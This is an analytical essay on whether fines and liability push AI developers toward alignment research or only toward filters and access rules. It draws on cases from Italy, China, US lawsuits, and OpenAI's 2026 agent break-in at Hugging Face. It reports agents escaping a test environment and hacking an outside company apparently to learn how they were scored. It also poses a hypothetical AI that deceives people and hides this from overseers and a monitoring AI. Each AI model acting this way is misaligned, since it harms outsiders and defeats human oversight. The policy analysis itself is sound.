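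Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to report a data breach and lacked proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

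Losing the Italian market for four weeks therefore led OpenAI to make visible changes, 20 months before it was fined. Even if the court had upheld the fine, OpenAI would have paid €15 million, well under 1% of its 2024 revenue. The changes concerned consent, information and access, as did most of the regulator's complaints, and none of them made ChatGPT more accurate.

### China's entry exam for chatbots

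China's main sanction is the loss of market access. Under rules in force since August 2023, the provider of a public chatbot is responsible for its output as the producer. Services that could influence public opinion must also register with the authorities, who test the model first. An early draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version replaced that figure with a reference to penalties in other laws, and it lets regulators suspend a service. For a large company, months of delay or a suspension would cost far more than the fine in the draft.

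A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024, says what a provider needs to prepare. A national standard that covers the same ground took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires:

- a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which the provider updates at least weekly
- at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining state power to discrimination and commercial secrets
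- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as Chinese history, politics, culture and ethnic groups.

To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Each of these last two samples must include at least 300 questions, so a model tested on the minimum could wrongly answer up to 15 questions and wrongly refuse up to 15 and still pass.

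China's limit on wrongful refusals is unusual because the laws discussed so far penalise developers for harmful answers and leave customers to punish over-refusal. A developer in China can't pass the test by refusing every question that mentions politics. This should encourage more precise safeguards, at least on the subjects the test covers. But the state wants chatbots to give its own account of Chinese history, so the limit promotes official messages more than it helps curious users.

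Chinese developers have both built filters and retrained their models. DeepSeek described its filter in a supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends any that match to another language model, which judges the risk against written rules. Users have seen DeepSeek's app begin an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then replace the text with an apology.

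Anyone can download R1 and run it without that system, but the downloaded model also avoids or distorts some political subjects. The American company Perplexity had to retrain R1 on about 40,000 prompts to remove this behaviour. Pressure from Chinese regulators had therefore changed the model itself, not only the software around it. The change was narrow, however, since a model can learn the official position on Taiwan without becoming more honest about other subjects, such as sedatives.

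The 2023 rules do push providers towards retraining in one respect, because a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem with measures such as further training. Courts have sometimes required less. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The company also had to prevent such pictures by methods including keyword filtering. The court didn't order it to remove Ultraman from the training data, because it was using somebody else's model.

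In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that AI providers have a strict duty to prevent prohibited content but only have to take reasonable care over accuracy. It dismissed the claim of a man who sued a developer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a university and then promised him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. A Chinese developer that responds to these incentives will put more effort into preventing prohibited content than into improving accuracy.

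### Legal threats or bad publicity?

The timing of these changes can't show whether the law or publicity led the companies to act. X restricted Grok on 14 January 2026, in the same week that it faced investigations, blocks in two countries and worldwide disgust. OpenAI introduced parental controls after a lawsuit that was also front-page news. Either company might have acted to calm its users, advertisers or investors even if it had ignored the law.

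The details of a developer's response can indicate what caused it. Grok's images angered people both in countries where they were legal and in countries where they weren't, but X blocked some of them only where they were illegal, which is hard to explain without the law. Similarly, ChatGPT refused to write certain names, including those of people who had threatened or criticised OpenAI, but other victims of false stories got no such protection. If OpenAI had been responding to general concern about accuracy, it would have had little reason to protect only some of the victims.

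By the same reasoning, publicity and commercial pressure probably explain more of OpenAI's work on sycophancy, which began without a lawsuit and applied to users everywhere. The October 2025 retraining is harder to attribute. It covered adults and went beyond suicide, but it came two months after the Raine lawsuit and focused on the kinds of conversation most likely to lead to another lawsuit.

The effect of legal action is therefore easiest to see in the shallowest measures, perhaps partly because they are easier to trace. Observers can trace a regional block to a jurisdiction and a name filter to a list of complaints, but nobody can tell by looking at a better-trained model which lawsuit, if any, prompted the improvement.

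| Harm | Legal threat | Main responses | Kind of response | State of the legal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Investigations from January 2026, a Dutch lawsuit, suits by Virginia and Oregon | Request filters, subscribers-only images and regional blocks, January 2026 | Filters and access rules | Dutch ban with daily penalties, March 2026; Ofcom and the Commission undecided |
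| ChatGPT's replies to people in distress | Private suits from August 2025, suits by Florida and eight other states in 2026 | Parental controls, September 2025; retrained GPT-5, October 2025; age estimates, January 2026; ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Access rules and retraining | Suits in nine states' courts, October 2026 |
| Character.AI's conversations with minors | Private suits from October 2024 | Separate model for minors, December 2024; ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025; promised safety lab | Retraining and filters, then a removed feature; some promised research | Families' suits settled, January 2026; bankruptcy, October 2026 |
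| ChatGPT's false statements about people | Threatened and actual defamation suits, complaints to European regulators | Blocked names, noticed in late 2024; web search | Filter and a new feature | OpenAI won the Walters case, May 2025 |
| ChatGPT's use of Italians' data | Italian order, March 2023 | Privacy notices, objection form and age confirmation, April 2023 | Access rule and user information | €15 million fine, December 2024; annulled, March 2026 |
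| Prohibited content in China | Refused registration or suspension, from August 2023 | Keyword lists, reviewing models and training on political subjects | Filters and narrow retraining | Continuing tests and registration |

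## Is there any sign that penalties have changed spending on alignment?

There is no good public evidence that penalties have changed spending on alignment. Legal threats have changed products, but a company can add parental controls or a filter without doing any more research into why its model misbehaves. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research spending but not the share that goes to alignment, so outsiders have to rely on partial measures.

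### What the measures miss

Staff numbers are the most obvious measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The same month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Neither company had yet paid a significant penalty for a harmful output, so penalties probably don't explain why one team shrank while the other grew.

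These figures also depend on whom a company counts. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards against cyberattacks before launching Fable 5, which raised its count of safety staff, but much of their work went into filters rather than alignment. A team could also do far more alignment research without hiring anyone, because models now do some of the work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

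Pledges of computing power are hard to interpret. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning very capable AI. If its computing power tripled every year after that, the whole pledge would equal less than 1% of what it had three years later. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team doing this work had never received anything close to its share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

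Published papers are easy to count, but they are an imperfect measure of spending because companies keep some research secret and one paper may cost a hundred times as much as another. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured safety's share of what AI companies publish. Its author thought the measurement was accurate but doubted that it tracked what really matters. Most counts of safety papers would also include work other than alignment, such as *Constitutional Classifiers*, which is about building a better filter.

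Companies' safety reports mostly describe models' test results rather than spending. Even a figure for total safety spending wouldn't help much unless it separated filters and refusal training from research into the causes of harmful outputs.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives its directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit, but doesn't commit them to spending any particular amount on safety.

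Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The total doesn't show how much of this is for alignment, because the same computers can be used to train a new product, run a filter or study why a model deceives people.

The accounts indicate how much a penalty might matter. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. Directors would certainly notice a fine that size, but Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter just on computing power rented at short notice.

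Anthropic also warned investors about legal risk in its IPO filing, where about 94 of roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that these pages disclose an open Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports Anthropic's warning that agents acting for users could expose the company to large claims. Nolan adds that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

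Anthropic's prospectus shows that its lawyers have thought about these risks, but not that its research budget has changed. A company describes risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue it for leaving them out.

Anthropic's IPO filing probably isn't a neutral guide to its safety spending. In it, the company warns that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is downplaying its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A company has a reason to understate its safety spending to investors and to overstate it when recruiting safety researchers or reassuring regulators.

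### Other reasons to spend

Losing a large customer can cost a developer more than a lawsuit. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September 2026. A year's revenue from one of them is more than the penalties for 400 violations at New York's maximum of $25,000 each. A customer might leave because an agent damaged its files, but it might also leave because the model refused too many harmless requests.

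A model can also harm its own developer. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour by its models inside the company could undermine its research or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. That gives it a reason to invest in alignment even if no court orders it to pay. Filtering customers' conversations wouldn't address these risks.

Staff also put pressure on developers. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026, warning that leading developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* Coxon had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, an industry publication. A developer that loses this reputation may struggle to recruit. However, Coxon also described the safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Mowshowitz similarly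 concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

### Does competition help or hurt?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) argues that competition lowers investment in safety. A developer that spends longer on safety may lose ground to its rivals. Developers also don't bear the full cost when their models harm people who never chose to use them.

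Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more encouraging result for one part of the market. The paper models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. They make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
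2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

Accidents, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agency money through fines or lost reputation. The agency's cost per sale, before the provider's fee, is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety training data and n is the provider's. ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carry over to the agency's business. b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. a covers everything else, including accidents that training can't prevent.

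An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can win customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this but the industry as a whole does not, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

The formulas show how large this effect could be. A cut in costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to one agency as to the industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ is how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With ten agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 4. If β is also 1, each agency wants twice as much safety training as would maximize the industry's profit.

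More competition doesn't necessarily make products safer, because it also reduces each agency's sales, and with them the value of preventing accidents. In the same example, an agency with nine rivals wants about a third less safety training than an agency with one rival. The industry's profit is also a low standard, because it leaves out harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for.

The result is less encouraging for the provider, whose position is closest to that of an AI developer. The provider profits from a safer model only by charging higher fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. The agencies together would pay for more safety training, but each negotiates separately, so the provider may do too little. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and add some safety training of their own. If the provider captures half the benefit and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of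 the data that would be best for the industry.

Fines increase safety investment in this model by raising b. But if they also apply to accidents that training can't prevent, they raise a, which makes the business less profitable and reduces investment. Moving liability from the agencies to the provider without increasing the total changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees. De Chiara and colleagues found that who was liable mattered a great deal, but their professionals couldn't see how accurate the tool was, whereas Tsoy's agencies know how much safety training the provider has done.

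Tsoy's safety training includes teaching a model to refuse, so higher investment in Tsoy's analysis needn't mean more alignment research. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks and any reward for launching before rivals, so it is compatible with much of what Bengio and colleagues argue. Competition may encourage companies to prevent accidents that would lose them customers, but still discourage them from spending time and money on preventing harm to outsiders. A penalty for that harm would give them a reason to take it into account.

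### Why did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how hard it is to identify the law's influence, even when the dates are known:

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- By 13 August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios.
- On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results.
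- From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.
- In November, it described new containment and review rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- On 16 November, California sued, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Under the new rules, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI must also review a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. It now prepares safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

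The legal threat came before both pauses, so it could have contributed to them. But OpenAI also had an obvious reason to stop in September, because a model had just got onto the internet when it wasn't supposed to. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that legal pressure affected OpenAI's decisions, and assume OpenAI would pause after such an incident 80% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. Learning that OpenAI paused should then raise our estimate only to 57%.

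The kind of changes the companies made doesn't settle whether penalties motivated them, either. Grok's regional blocks applied where particular laws did, but OpenAI's containment rules apply to its own research regardless of where its customers are, which suggests an engineering motive. The reviews and safety cases are more ambiguous because they could catch a dangerous model but would also help OpenAI show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

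The documents that the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep could eventually provide better evidence. The law probably mattered little if managers had decided on the new rules before the lawyers got involved, but a lot if engineers had proposed the same rules months earlier and managers approved them only after the attorneys general wrote.

Even then, most of these changes would not count as alignment. Removing a model's internet access limits what it can do but doesn't change its goals. The pauses must have been expensive, but a developer can stop work for 11 days without investigating why its model misbehaved. Preparing a safety case could lead to alignment research if OpenAI couldn't make a convincing argument without it.

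### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would compare companies that became exposed to a penalty at different times, using those not yet exposed as the baseline, much as the study of cloud data did for the GDPR.

Researchers would most need to measure harms that carry no penalty. Suppose a law penalises chatbots for encouraging self-harm, and researchers test whether models also flatter users about bad investments. The share of flattering replies falls from 40% to 28% at companies subject to the law, and from 38% to 32% at other companies. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these falls of 12 and 6 percentage points, which is 6 points. Researchers would also need to measure penalised harms and over-refusal, and use all three results together to work out how the companies had responded.

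| Penalised harms | Unpenalised harms | Refusals of harmless requests | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | No change | Rise | Crude filters or refusal training |
| Fall | No change | No change | Precise filters or narrow retraining |
| Fall | Fall | No change | Alignment work |
| Fall | Rise | Any | Staff moved from alignment to filtering |

Comparing companies is a better way to detect alignment work than comparing product lines within one company, though the second looks easier. Suppose a company sells the same model as a chatbot for teenagers and as a coding assistant, and only the chatbot is exposed to penalties. A filter on the chatbot would show up clearly in a comparison of the two products. But if the company corrected the model itself, both products would improve, and researchers might conclude that the penalty had done nothing.

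The companies' exposure to penalties should also come from something other than their own conduct, such as the date a law takes effect. A company often gets sued just after its model has behaved unusually badly, and the next version might be better even without the lawsuit. Measurements need to start early, because companies may act before a law applies, as some probably did with the GDPR, and continue for several years, because alignment research is slow. The test questions should be secret and resemble real conversations, since developers could train on known questions and models can sometimes detect tests.

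The small number of leading developers is a harder problem. If three of six companies were exposed to penalties, there would be a one in 20 chance that those three would improve more than all the others even if penalties had no effect. Adding smaller companies would help only if they train their own models. Researchers could also ask developers for confidential figures on the staff and computing power they devote to filters, refusal training and research into the causes of harmful outputs. Those figures would show investment in alignment even where the research had failed. Galasso and Luo studied medical devices using patents and FDA applications, but AI has no comparable public record.

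New York's chatbot law offers one opportunity to study whether penalties affect investment in alignment, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exposes some developers more than others. A company that sells only to businesses faces much less risk of penalties than one whose chatbot is popular with teenagers. Researchers would need to test current models before that date and keep the results, because companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

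## Can penalties for small incidents lower the risk of a catastrophe?

Sycophancy and careless medical advice mostly injure people one at a time, and a large developer can pay for harm on that scale. Alignment research matters most for preventing harms that no developer could pay for, such as an agent disabling a country's power grid to pursue its own goal. Even if courts still functioned after a disaster like that, they could take everything the developer owned and still leave most of the victims uncompensated.

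### Harms larger than the company

Shavell analysed this difficulty in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would spare potential victims $500 million a year in expected harm but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer will turn it down. A precaution that halved the size of the disaster instead of its probability would save the developer nothing, because $500 billion of damage would also bankrupt it.

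A wealthier developer can pay for more of the harm it causes, but one worth $500 billion would still expect to pay for only half of the expected harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous sum unfair. Some companies can't pay even for ordinary injuries, and Character.AI may be one of them since its bankruptcy.

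A negligence rule can work better than strict liability here. If a precaution costs $40 million and courts regard it as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a disaster, so it saves the full $50 million. Under strict liability, the same precaution would save only $25 million, so the developer would not take it. This advantage applies only to precautions that courts already expect, which excludes alignment methods that nobody has developed yet.

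### Charging for the risk in advance

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making the developer pay earlier, in smaller cases that reveal the larger risk. He calls a risk uninsurable if the resulting harm would be too large for anyone to pay. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue:

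1. The court awards ordinary compensation. A hundred participants have each suffered $100,000 of harm, so the total is $10 million.
2. The court considers whether the failure could easily have been much worse. This system was willing to deceive its overseers, and the people who deployed it probably couldn't have known that it would stop at one drug trial.
3. The jury estimates the uninsurable risk. In the example, deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, so the expected harm was $2 billion.
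4. The court adds that $2 billion as punitive damages, which gives each participant another $20 million.

The monitoring arrangement in the example is realistic. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that non-profit evaluators have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models.

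An award of $2 billion is right only if deploying such a system always leads to a successful lawsuit. Otherwise, the award should be divided by the probability of a successful lawsuit, like any other penalty that offenders sometimes escape. Suppose certain conduct carries an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a smaller incident whose damages the company can pay. The award should then be $1 billion ÷ 0.1, or $10 billion, which a company worth $50 billion can afford.

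The next table gives the award needed for a $1 trillion catastrophe under different estimates.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Award if half of such conduct leads to a payable incident | Award if one time in ten | Award if one time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10m | $20m | $100m | $1bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100m | $200m | $1bn | $10bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1bn | $2bn | $10bn | $100bn |
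| 1 in 100 | $10bn | $20bn | $100bn | $1tn |

The developer worth $50 billion couldn't pay the three largest awards, so the judgment-proof problem returns when catastrophe is likely or smaller incidents are rare. With a 1-in-1,000 risk, it returns once fewer than one in 50 cases of such conduct lead to an incident whose damages the developer can pay. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly if developers expect few of these warning shots. A model that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage would produce very few.

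### The limits on punitive damages

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, and Weil thinks they should, because a developer can create a large risk without malice.

Courts have less freedom over the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. That suggests a limit of about $90 million in punitive damages when the compensation is $10 million. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation, and a $10 billion award would be 1,000 times. If the developer pays $90 million one time in ten, it expects to pay $9 million for a risk with an expected cost of $1 billion.

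The limit is flexible. In 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, although the actual loss was only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. That reasoning might support large awards for near misses, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case. The drug trial's participants could therefore argue that they might have died, but a jury couldn't punish the developer for nearly all of the $1 trillion, which would have been harm to people outside the case.

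A statute can't override these constitutional rulings, so the full proposal seems to need either the Supreme Court to change its mind or some payment other than punitive damages.

### Regulators or juries?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should mainly fill gaps until legislatures pass safety rules. The judgment-proof problem is only one of their reasons. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Most claims settle without a ruling that other developers could learn from, and the rest can take years. A regulator can require precautions before anyone is hurt, even from a company that could never pay for a disaster.

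Weil replies that regulators are good at enforcing well-established practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A developer that expects to pay for its risks has a reason to look for methods that no regulator has thought of. This is his best argument, and it supports alignment research in particular. Courts are slow, so he wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case arises, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

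Politicians have become more interested in liability since the summer of 2026. Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Senators from both parties have also pushed for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three legal changes that would hold companies responsible for catastrophic risks as well as for what their systems do.

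A jury probably couldn't choose the right row of the table. Weil concedes that this problem is "formidable", but says regulators are worse placed to solve it because they must estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study how a particular system failed.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often use a much rougher estimate. A $20 million precaution that halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring if the risk is above 1 in 25,000. A regulator who is unsure whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 should therefore require it either way. A jury, however, would award $10 billion at the higher risk and $1 billion at the lower one.

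Juries don't all have to be accurate for deterrence to work, since a developer cares about the average award it can expect. But large errors weaken deterrence when the developer can't pay the largest awards in full. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but nine juries in ten would award $1 billion and the tenth would award $91 billion. The average award is still $10 billion, but a developer that can pay at most $50 billion expects to pay only $5.9 billion.

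The policy analyst Dean Ball is more sceptical of liability in general. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares supporters of AI liability to earlier tort reformers and grants that they "have a point", since users with little technical expertise may be unable to carry all the risk. He mainly objects that judges and juries would set policy for a new technology one lawsuit at a time, so developers couldn't tell in advance what the law required. In 2025 he proposed an alternative in which developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies under government oversight, in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models.

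The kind of statute Weil wants would partly answer this criticism by setting out who pays and when. It wouldn't set the amount, which is most of what a developer would want to know because awards can differ a hundredfold.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last is plausible if a developer has to pay for harm caused by its customers' apps, because it may then prefer to run the apps itself. Weil responds to the general worry that liability would hinder innovation by arguing that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise the benefits separately.

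### Do small and large failures have the same cause?

Even a perfectly calculated award reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the developer prevents small incidents in a way that also prevents a catastrophe. Other industries have learned that preventing small incidents doesn't automatically prevent large ones. In 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. Preventing slips and falls does very little to prevent such an accident, yet an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe.

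The $10 billion award from earlier could lead an AI developer into the same mistake. The developer has a 10% chance of a payable incident and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and it can respond in two ways:

- **Alignment research** that halves both risks. This reduces the chance of an incident from 10% to 5% and saves the developer $500 million in expected awards. It is also worth $500 million to the potential victims of a catastrophe, so the incentive is exactly right.
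- **A filter** that prevents 90% of the incidents but only 9% of the catastrophes. This saves the developer $900 million, although its effect on catastrophic risk is worth only $90 million.

If the two cost about the same, the developer will choose the filter. It will also have fewer small incidents to learn from afterwards.

Weil acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small harms might not reduce the uninsurable risk proportionally, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. A court could adjust for such a mismatch by scaling the award to how much catastrophic risk falls relative to incidents. The filter reduces catastrophic risk by a tenth as much as it reduces incidents, so the court would award $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The filter would then save the developer $90 million, which is what it is worth, but research would save only $50 million, a tenth of its value. A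 single award can't give the right incentive for both, because reducing it to suit the filter leaves developers with too little incentive to do research.

Small incidents vary a good deal in how closely they are related to catastrophic risk. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. The people Google's summaries misdescribe deserve a remedy, but a model usually writes a defamatory sentence because it has filled a gap in its knowledge with something plausible or mixed up its sources. Google could fix this by checking each summary against the pages it cites, but doing so would not show whether an agent would break into a computer to finish a task. An award for defamation should therefore include little or nothing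 for catastrophic risk.

To make this distinction, courts need to know why a model misbehaved, which they may not need to know for ordinary liability. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. But the court can't tell just from the car running the light whether it had a dirty camera or had learned to ignore signals when running late. Punitive damages should be very different for those two faults, even though the compensation should be the same.

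### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest near miss so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Agents running on those models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Per the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

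Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, concluded that they mostly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. The known damage was modest. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) described the data the agents had reportedly taken by late July as "fairly benign". But agents that would attack an outside company over a test score might have attacked a hospital if one had been in the way.

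A simple calculation shows how a break-in can be stronger evidence of catastrophic risk than a defamatory sentence. Assume that one model in ten will break rules whenever they block its goal, that such a model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that other models carry no such risk. Before any incident, the risk from a new model is 1 in 1,000. Assume also that 55% of the rule-breaking models would produce a break-in like this one, compared with 5% of the others, which might do so because of a badly built test. After a break-in, the chance that the model is a rule-breaker rises from 10% to 55%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to about 1 in 180. Both kinds would write defamatory sentences about equally often, so such a sentence leaves the risk at 1 in 1,000.

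It is still unclear whether the break-in exposed a badly built test or a problem with the models themselves. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on the answer. If the models escaped by themselves, the whole field has a new problem, but if an engineer set up the test badly, the mistake is one company's. Both could be true, since a badly built test gives agents an opportunity to escape and their dispositions determine whether they take it. Stronger containment would fix the test, but only alignment research would fix the dispositions.

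No court can currently apply Weil's idea to the incident. Punitive damages require an injured party to sue, and Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, said at the end of July that the company wouldn't take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued instead on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that its safety assurances were deceptive. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened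 its safeguards since the incident.

The state also wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law. As with New York's chatbot law, the total depends on how violations are counted. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. The court could reach a far larger total by counting every customer misled by OpenAI's safety claims, but that total would reflect the number of customers rather than the risk of a catastrophe.

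Frequent incidents should make it easier to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe. If a testing programme carries an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion and produces 80 incidents, the developer needs to pay only $12.5 million per incident. But that works only if it pays for every incident, and most injure nobody who could sue. If only one in 80 leads to a payment, that payment has to be $1 billion. A developer facing such a large payment would have a strong reason not to report the other 79. The state already accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

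California's legal argument also favours a better test environment with closer monitoring. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has already taken steps towards fixing this. Such fixes would reduce the risk of catastrophe during testing, when developers run models without their usual safeguards. They would do much less once customers connect the finished models to the internet, where an agent still willing to break into other people's computers would have many targets.

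## Which kinds of penalty would reward alignment work rather than filtering?

OpenAI could address much of California's complaint by containing its models better, just as a chatbot company can avoid most penalties for harmful replies by adding a filter. A legislature or court that wanted to reward alignment work would have to base the penalty on something else, such as whether the developer followed its own safety plan, or how its model behaves on questions nobody has complained about. Such penalties have hardly been tried on AI yet, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

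### Fines for breaking a published safety plan

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that fine developers over their safety procedures rather than their models' outputs. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027. The main duties in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begin a year later.

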